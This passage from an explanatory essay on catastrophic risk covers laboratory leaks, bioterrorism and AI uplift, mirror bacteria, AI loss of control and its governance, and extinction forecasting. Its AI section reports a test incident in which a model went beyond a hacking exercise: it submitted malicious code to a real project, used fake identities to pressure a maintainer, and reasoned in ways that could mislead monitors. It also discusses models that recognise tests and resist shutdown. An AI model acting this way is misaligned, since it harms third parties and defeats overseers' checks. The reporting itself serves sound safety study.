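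The scientific question is still open. Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues (2026), in *COVID's origins*, wrote as 23 of the 27 original members of the World Health Organisation's expert group on the subject. They had found that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that there can be no certainty without more data. China has not handed over hundreds of early viral sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories, the organisation's director-general said in CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) nevertheless presents a laboratory as the true origin. The argument flared up again in July 2026 when the diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former US infectious disease chief, came out, according to Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*

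Even a clear result would have been weaker evidence than it seems. The stakes were equal, so Pinker could sensibly have taken the bet even if he thought the chance of such a disaster by the end of 2020 was 30%. Spread over four years, that is about 8.5% a year, an alarming risk.

The outcome is also lopsided as evidence. Compare a pessimist who thinks the annual risk is 5% with an optimist who thinks it is 0.5%:

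chance of no such event in 18 years: 0.95^18 ≈ 40% for the pessimist, 0.995^18 ≈ 91% for the optimist

chance of at least one: 60% for the pessimist, 9% for the optimist

Eighteen years without a disaster favour the optimist's estimate by only 2.3 to one, while a single disaster favours the pessimist's by seven to one. Whether the virus leaked from a laboratory therefore matters a great deal for estimating the risk.

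### Accidents in laboratories

A possible precedent from 1977 weakens Pinker's argument that there has been none. That year, a strain of influenza that had vanished two decades earlier reappeared and infected millions of people around the world. It was fairly mild, partly because many older people were already immune. Manheim and Lewis (2022) report in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* that human action almost certainly introduced it, though nobody knows whether it came from a laboratory accident, a trial of a live vaccine or a deliberate release. If it was an accident, bioerror caused a pandemic 25 years before Rees began to warn about it.

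The other accidents on their list of 71 incidents were much smaller. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, became the last person to die of smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that kept the virus, but how it reached her is still uncertain. In 1979 workers at a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk removed a filter for cleaning and, after a misunderstanding, anthrax escaped and killed dozens of people, possibly more than 100. In 2004 two researchers in Beijing caught SARS, a relative of Covid-19. It spread to at least six other people and killed one researcher's mother before health officials contained it. Isolation was effective because SARS patients mostly became infectious after they fell ill. A virus that spreads before symptoms appear would have been much harder to stop.

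Most laboratory accidents infect nobody. American laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, and none of these killed anyone or spread further. Canadian law requires laboratories to report incidents. In *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) counted 361 confirmed exposures between 2016 and 2022. In *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) described nine that led to infections, six of them with *Salmonella* or *E. coli*.

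Few countries keep records as good as Canada's. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues found reports of 712 human infections worldwide from 2000 to 2024 in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, but the true number must be higher. An earlier search of medical papers found only three of Manheim and Lewis's 71 incidents. Many of the others became public because a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, demanded records from American universities. Laboratories have reason to keep accidents quiet, since they may lose funding after one.

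The risk of a pandemic from laboratory error is roughly

number of laboratories × infections per laboratory per year × chance that an infection starts a pandemic

In a hypothetical case, 50 laboratories work on viruses that could cause a pandemic. If each has one infection every 200 years on average, and one infection in 25 starts a pandemic, the annual risk of a pandemic is 50 × 0.005 × 0.04 = 1%. Yet a scientist could work in one of these laboratories for 40 years and have a four-in-five chance of never seeing an infection. Researchers who say their own laboratory has always been safe may therefore be right, even though its work contributes to a serious risk.

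### The influenza experiments

The last factor in that calculation depends on what the laboratories make. The two influenza experiments that Rees often cites, which came to light in 2011, used H5N1 bird flu. This virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. The two teams altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how influenza spreads among humans. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, called his own experiment "stupid" and the resulting virus probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. His team's published paper was less frightening, since none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air died.

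Fouchier and his defenders said that such work shows which natural mutations to watch for and lets vaccine makers start earlier. Critics replied that this benefit was speculative, while an escaped virus could start the pandemic the work was supposed to prevent. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that might help an attacker. In March 2012 it dropped this request for the revised papers, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Meanwhile, 39 researchers agreed to stop similar experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

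*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the rules that came afterwards. From 2013 the US health department would fund such work on H5N1 only if the new virus could also arise naturally. This test is sensible because, if a virus would never appear in nature, the only likely source of an outbreak is the research itself, and a vaccine would protect people only from a danger the research had created.

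In 2014 leading US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax they believed was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild influenza sample with H5N1. The government paused funding for some of the riskiest experiments until 2017. A 2024 policy covered more pathogens but dropped the natural-origin test and, like earlier rules, did not apply to privately funded research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

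### Aum Shinrikyo and the gap between wanting and doing

There are far fewer recorded cases of deliberate attack. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more money than almost any terrorist group and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax and with botulinum toxin, and it also tried to obtain Ebola. All these attempts failed. An expert quoted by Manheim and Lewis suggests that the cult may have had the wrong agents or poor facilities, or may not have known how to use them.

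This supports Pinker's view that complicated plots usually go wrong, but it also supports Rees, because the police did not stop any of it. Investigators learned of the biological programme only after the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A better-run group could have had years to correct its mistakes.

In the only deadly case of modern bioterrorism, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five. Investigators concluded that the sender was a US biodefence researcher who already had the necessary skills and had taken the anthrax from work. Manheim and Lewis conclude that governments that train more people to handle such organisms, in order to defend against terrorists, may create a bigger threat than the terrorists do.

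Tens of thousands of scientists have the ability that Aum lacked but do not share its intent. If a group like Aum appears once a decade and has a one in 100 chance of success, the annual risk of a successful attack is 0.1%. If its chance of success rose to one in 10, the annual risk would rise to 1%, even if nobody became more violent.

### Whether AI narrows the gap

AI could raise that chance by giving ambitious amateurs help they would otherwise need from an expert. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and the results depend heavily on whether the task is done on a computer or at a laboratory bench.

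AI does very well on written questions. In April 2025 researchers from SecureBio and other organisations published a test of 322 questions on practical virology problems. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and beat 94% of the virologists. The following month Anthropic reported a small trial of its Claude Opus 4 model, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. In a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it.

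It is less clear that AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In a trial that the research group Active Site published in February 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks similar to some of the steps in producing a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the margin of error ran from 0.7 to 2.6, so AI might have made no difference or more than doubled the chance of success.

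The bench trial is the better guide to what a complete beginner could do, because a good written plan does not provide laboratory skill. But the trial is out of date, since today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, and it leaves out people with training. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with the policy researcher Richard Moulange, describes Anthropic research in which biologists with doctorates got meaningfully better at weapons-relevant tasks with AI, and the effect grew with each new model. If that pattern holds, a small trained team like Aum's is a greater worry than an untrained person working alone.

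In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists on the SecureBio test. Most of the experts thought AI was at least five years from that level, but o3 appeared to have reached it already. An annual chance of 0.3% means a chance of about 7% over 25 years, and 1.5% a year means about 31%. The experts also thought that stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on DNA orders would cut the annual chance from 1.5% to 0.4%.

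### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make, could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from one form. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Immune systems rely on recognising the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to detect these bacteria. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control them either.

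They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require a large investment. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells themselves. They called on researchers not to make such organisms, and on funders not to pay for them, unless strong new evidence showed the organisms would be safe. They did not object to work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

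Scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, though its advice is not binding. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works on mirror molecules, thinks a mirror organism is still very far off and has defended research in the field against calls to stop it. The disagreement is mostly about where research should stop, since better mirror molecules would also bring a mirror cell somewhat closer.

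Mirror bacteria may be an example of what Bostrom calls a black ball, recognised before anyone has made them. He doubts that people can reliably recognise such dangers in advance, and one example hardly refutes him. But the scientists most capable of making mirror bacteria were among the first to argue against it, and they give up little by stopping early because no industry depends on the organisms yet.

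### Agreements among scientists and states

Researchers had restrained themselves in this way before. The DNA moratorium that Rees admires began in 1974. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that matched containment to the risk. The moratorium held partly because few laboratories could do the work.

Rees is probably right that a global, commercial field could not repeat this for techniques that thousands of laboratories already use, but he may be too pessimistic about frontier research. The 2012 influenza pause needed only 39 signatures, and very few laboratories could attempt a mirror cell today.

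The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides no inspectors to check that they comply. The Soviet Union joined and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Sverdlovsk was part of that programme, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths there on contaminated meat. The US State Department thinks that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes now, though Russia denies having one.

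States spent years negotiating a system of inspections until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In 2022 they set up a working group that took up verification again. Inspectors would find equipment that also has legitimate uses, as Rees points out, and a weapons team could destroy the evidence in an afternoon. Inspections could still make a large state programme harder to hide, but they would do almost nothing about a lone researcher.

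Checks on DNA orders are better suited to preventing deliberate attacks. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA, and responsible suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. But most countries leave these checks to the companies. Even if suppliers with 80% of the market screen their orders, a determined attacker can try the rest. Screening would work far better if every large market required it, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

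Screening software also has to keep up with advances in AI. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening programs often missed them. The team worked with the companies on a fix before publishing. The improved programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, though an attacker could try more than one design.

The newest agreement, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, deals mainly with what happens after an outbreak starts. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part. The agreement explicitly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, which should reassure people who share Caplan's fear of world government.

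The Assembly left the hardest part of the agreement, an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, for later negotiation. Scientists need samples and genetic sequences quickly to make tests and vaccines, and poorer countries want a guarantee that they will get some of the products. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their output of pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO and donate at least half of that. The annex has to specify who must share what, and on what terms. No country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it.

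Early warning can be funded without waiting for this. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026.

### Extinction or collapse

According to *Exaggerating the risks*, a series critical of longtermist claims, disease is confirmed to have driven only one mammal extinct, a rat on Christmas Island. Humanity's long survival is also evidence that natural diseases are very unlikely to kill everyone. But Ord's estimate of one in 30 for pandemics rests on pathogens that people might engineer, for which the past is no guide.

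Simple mathematics suggests that even an engineered virus would struggle to reach everyone. In the standard textbook model, people mix at random and nobody changes their behaviour. If each patient would at first infect R others, the share of people who escape infection, s, satisfies

s = e^(−R(1 − s))

For R = 4, s is about 2%, or 160 million people today. For an extremely contagious disease with R = 10, it is about 0.005%, or nearly 400,000 people. Even a virus that killed everyone it infected would leave these people alive. In reality, many more would escape infection by hiding. The model does not cover several diseases released together, or an organism like a mirror bacterium that could survive in soil and attack crops.

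Forecasters disagree widely about the remaining risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.01% chance that one would cause extinction. Experts on biological risk gave 3% and 1%. Their estimate was about four times as high for a catastrophe and a hundred times as high for extinction. A planner who cares mainly about people now alive can largely ignore the disagreement about extinction.

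A disease with a fatality rate far below 100% could still cause collapse. Covid-19 killed fewer than one in 100 of those it infected, and most people who ran power stations, water works and food shops kept going to work. If a disease killed one in three, many of these workers would reasonably stay at home, and people who had never caught it would begin to die from lack of water and food. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, therefore wants governments to stockpile high-quality protective masks for essential workers. At an assumed $50 each, reusable masks for 20 million workers would cost a billion dollars, the same amount Rees would spend on asteroids every year.

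## Machine intelligence: loss of control, misuse and dependence

Someone might use AI to make a pathogen. AI could also cause a catastrophe that nobody intended, if people lost control of it or could no longer manage without it.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, and people cannot stop them. Misuse means that people use AI to do harm, for example to attack a power grid. Dependence means that a society hands essential work to AI systems and cannot function when they fail.

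Loss of control is the most direct route to extinction, because a system with its own aims might have a reason to kill any survivors. Misuse could be as deadly as whatever weapon the attacker obtained, and could also help a government impose the lasting tyranny that Caplan fears. The worst likely result of dependence is collapse rather than extinction, because a failed control system has no aims and people who could farm without electricity would probably survive.

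Rees stresses dependence. He told Keen On America that a catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years was perhaps more likely than ever, but he was thinking mainly of failing networks and engineered diseases.

AI could make networks more fragile by giving them a shared fault. If ten countries ran their power grids with the same AI model, one flaw could disable all ten at once. Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Technicians repaired most of the damage within days, but engineers who had not run a grid by hand for ten years might take much longer to restore power.

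Dependence also makes loss of control more dangerous. A country that runs its grid, ports and hospitals through AI can't switch off a misbehaving system without causing the breakdown that Rees fears.

### From Good's machine to a book about extinction

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that humans could lose control of intelligent machines in a 1965 essay. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

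An explosion follows only if each improvement makes the next one quicker. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The time for n improvements is

(1 − r^n)/(1 − r) years

If the first improvement takes a year, and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then with r = 0.8 ten improvements take about four and a half years, and no number of improvements takes more than five. With r = 1.25, ten improvements take 33 years. Better machines lower r, but researchers tend to use up the easy ideas first, which raises it. I. J. Good did not show which effect would be larger.

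In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California doubt that the machine would be obedient. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its aims into it, and nobody can read its aims from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply none. A system trained to be helpful could likewise acquire an aim that produces helpful behaviour during training but different behaviour once the system has more options.

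A machine could achieve almost any aim more easily if it had more resources and wasn't switched off. It might kill people without hating them, either as a side effect of covering the Earth with factories and power stations or to prevent them from building a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would win any conflict with humans, so developers would have to get its aims right the first time.

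This answers Pinker's point that an intelligent machine need not want power, since power would help it achieve any goal. The weaker step is from "aims that are not quite what we intended" to "aims that leave no room for people". Training might instil a firm enough aversion to killing even if it failed in many other ways, and people might use weaker AI systems to catch a dangerous one early. The argument is plausible, but the claim in the book's title holds only if every step is nearly certain. Four independent steps that were each 80% likely would give a chance of only 41%, though that would still be horrifying.

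### AI that speeds up AI research

The best public evidence on Good's first step comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

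Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the researchers thought perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. But they found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

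The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

The estimate alarmed people who already feared an intelligence explosion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, and called this a naive extrapolation. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought progress this fast would be "likely to cause everyone to die", though it might go well.

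Rees expects progress in AI to level off. Kundu, in *TL;DR Shorts*, reports that Rees compares it with space travel, where only 12 years separated the first satellite from the first Moon landing and little followed, and with airliners, which have barely changed since the jumbo jet. These examples are good reasons not to assume that rapid progress will continue indefinitely, but governments cut spending on space after the Moon landings, and AI, unlike rockets, can help to design its successors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

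METR's estimate is evidence against the view that AI can't speed up its own development. It doesn't show that r will stay below 1, because the pace could double once and later slow. It also concerns the speed of progress, not the aims of the resulting systems, so it is evidence for only half of the extinction argument.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which applies when AI doubles the normal pace of progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what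 it had observed in current ones.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. In 9 of its 43 runs, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

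In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The code was not accepted, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI staff discovered the problem after seeing data leave a test system through an anonymity network, and that they acknowledged their own choices had partly enabled it.

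The institute's researchers then replayed that run in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They edited the model's written summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once they had added about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they described an attack as harmful when asked.

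The model's reasoning often included invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated. Such arguments make monitoring harder because they may mislead software that checks an AI's reasoning for signs of danger. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the model's behaviour in a separate incident.

These results support Yudkowsky and Soares on one important point. Training had taught the model to recognise a harmful act in conversation without reliably stopping it from committing one during a long task. But the model was pursuing the goal its testers had set, by means they had not allowed, and it failed when the project did not accept its code. To cause extinction, a system would have to keep a dangerous aim across many situations and overcome organised resistance.

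A newer model, Opus 5.5, never attacked in these replays, but its reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Researchers therefore can't be sure it is safer. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 10% of all other situations. It would misbehave in 1% of tests but 10% of real cases.

### Where scientists agree

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working without supervision. It also reported that tests before release were becoming less reliable because models could more often distinguish tests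 from real use.

Several companies reportedly added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Early evidence suggests that people who rely on AI may think less critically and accept its mistakes too readily.

Some of the experts consider a loss of control implausible and others consider it likely, much as Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares. The experts wrote before AISI's incident and METR's assessment, so their reassurance about existing systems is the finding that most needs updating.

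### A panel, a compact and a ban

The least demanding international proposal is already in place. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss its findings. The 40-member panel covers only non-military AI. It can assess evidence but cannot inspect a company or make rules. A trusted common account of the risks would help governments that can't afford their own experts. But a panel that depended on published research would have missed most of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic.

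The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a wider system centred on the UN. The conference is based in Beijing, and Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the work with the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi. China has separately proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A UN system would include countries that have no leading AI company but would also be harmed by a disaster, though it would move slowly if every government had to agree.

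*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) supports a lighter Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, with shared definitions, minimum safeguards and joint responses. Britain wants a similar agreement from the G20, which includes both the United States and China. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Compulsory disclosure would be the most valuable of these measures, because other governments need to hear about a failure like AISI's before they repeat it. But Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law on AI, and principles alone would not oblige a company to open its records.

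Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, proposes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. He and more than 800 other prominent people had signed a call in 2025 for a prohibition until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public consents. Browne argues that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control.

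A ban on superintelligence would need a limit that inspectors could check, but nobody can measure superintelligence before building it. Governments have therefore used the amount of computing in a training run as a proxy, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Yudkowsky and Soares would go much further and place any cluster of more than eight of the best 2024 chips under international monitoring.

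### Where the nuclear analogy holds and fails

Most plans for inspection borrow from nuclear control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency to set safeguards and check that countries enforce them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips.

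The analogy works best for the physical equipment. Belfield expected that a leading training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people, which would be hard to hide. Chip supply is also unusually concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59.

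Inspectors could find a data centre much more easily than they could tell what its chips were doing, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. Belfield describes a partial solution in which inspectors send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be in use for an undeclared training run. Chips also emit no radiation, so a small hidden store would be harder to find than one of uranium.

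Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies are building the most advanced AI, and a treaty binds a company only if its government passes and enforces a law. This is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because private firms run many nuclear power stations under strict inspection, and Belfield thought regulators would need to watch only five to ten AI companies.

The analogy with nuclear weapons fails most badly because trained models can be copied. A model is a file, so a thief can take a copy without the owner losing anything, whereas the uranium in one bomb can't also be in another. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had security good enough to reliably stop criminal gangs or insiders. Running a stolen or published model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so controls on training would come too late.

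Nuclear diplomacy was also slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after that. If AI companies now make as much progress in one year as they used to make in two, a 12-year delay would allow 24 years of progress at the earlier pace.

Belfield admits that his plan depends on computing power continuing to drive progress. METR is confident that computing did not cause the recent acceleration, which weakens the case for his plan. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years, far below the threshold. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting more companies.

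The nuclear analogy can still be useful as a warning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds that many use it to identify what won't work. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it appeared to preserve American dominance, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Hatz also notes that governments in 1945 had seen Hiroshima, whereas they do not yet agree about the danger from AI. Browne adds that a nuclear weapon cannot copy itself or resist being shut down.

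### Washington's objections

The US government objects to strong regulation partly because it would slow a valuable industry. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill AI just as it was taking off. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against them.

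The US government also fears losing the AI race to China. Greminger quotes Trump as saying in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". In November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Fear of China is a strong argument against the United States slowing down alone, but it is also a reason to want a limit that binds both countries, if each could verify that the other was complying. Competition can prevent even a developer that wants to slow down from doing so. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for restraint.

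The objection to centralised control has more force against Belfield's plan, because an agency that decided who could import chips would have enormous power. The United States and its allies also already dominate the chip supply chain, so Washington would be sharing its advantage. On the Chinese side, the World Internet Conference report says export controls and "technological blockades" make countries less willing to cooperate, so the restrictions that give Belfield's agreement its leverage could also keep China out of it.

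Browne's argument that no state wants an uncontrollable technology persuades only governments that think they would lose control. Suppose a government expects to gain G by winning the race, compared with a joint halt, and to lose nine times as much if the technology escapes control. If p is the chance of losing control, racing looks worthwhile when

(1 − p) × G > p × 9G

which is true whenever p is below 10%. A government that put the chance at 5% would race and one that put it at 20% would want the halt, even if they agreed about everything else.

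## How to weigh an event whose probability is tiny or unknown

No government can use past cases to check its estimate of the chance of losing control of AI. The evidence is much better for natural disasters, because humans have always lived with them.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that record to put a ceiling on the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has identified. They assumed a constant annual risk μ, so that the chance of surviving for t years is

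e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the risk is almost certainly lower. If it were one in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the risk is probably lower than that too. If we count instead from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the annual risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to one in 870,000, or about one in 8,700 a century. Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six.

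This record might mislead, because only a species that survived long enough to invent science could look back on it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the problem with models in which the ability to do science arises by chance. If the risk were very high, most of the few species that survived to invent science would have done so quickly, so humanity's long history is evidence against a very high risk. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the ceiling of one in 14,000 by only about a fifth.

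The bias becomes severe only if science can almost never appear early, for example because it always takes 200,000 years to develop. That seems unlikely, since artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. Other species also provide a check, such as *Homo erectus*, which lasted more than 1.7 million years.

The ceiling applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, so it does not cover new technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for far too short a time to set a similar ceiling, and machines more capable than people do not yet exist. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that the risks from new technology are probably larger than the natural ones. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the lower of Kennedy's odds would put the risk of extinction in 1962 at one in 3,000, more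 than four times their most cautious ceiling for natural risks.

The record does not rule out a natural collapse of civilisation. By one estimate, a volcanic eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happens about every 17,000 years, or a chance of about 0.6% per century. People in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after an enormous eruption 74,000 years ago, but the world now has eight billion people who depend on a few main crops.

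### A tournament about extinction

Where there is no record, researchers can ask well-informed people to guess, and try to make them guess carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the institute and Bridget Williams.

Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers designed these stages to reward persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so on the long-range questions participants earned rewards for predicting one another's forecasts.

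The median estimates for 2100 were still far apart at the end. In the rows on AI, the experts are specialists in AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

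The experts' estimate is about twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction. The tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce agreed estimates, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups did not converge. Few people changed their minds, even though they could win money by persuading others.

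In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose deadlines had passed. The superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate, and people who did well on these questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the rest. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

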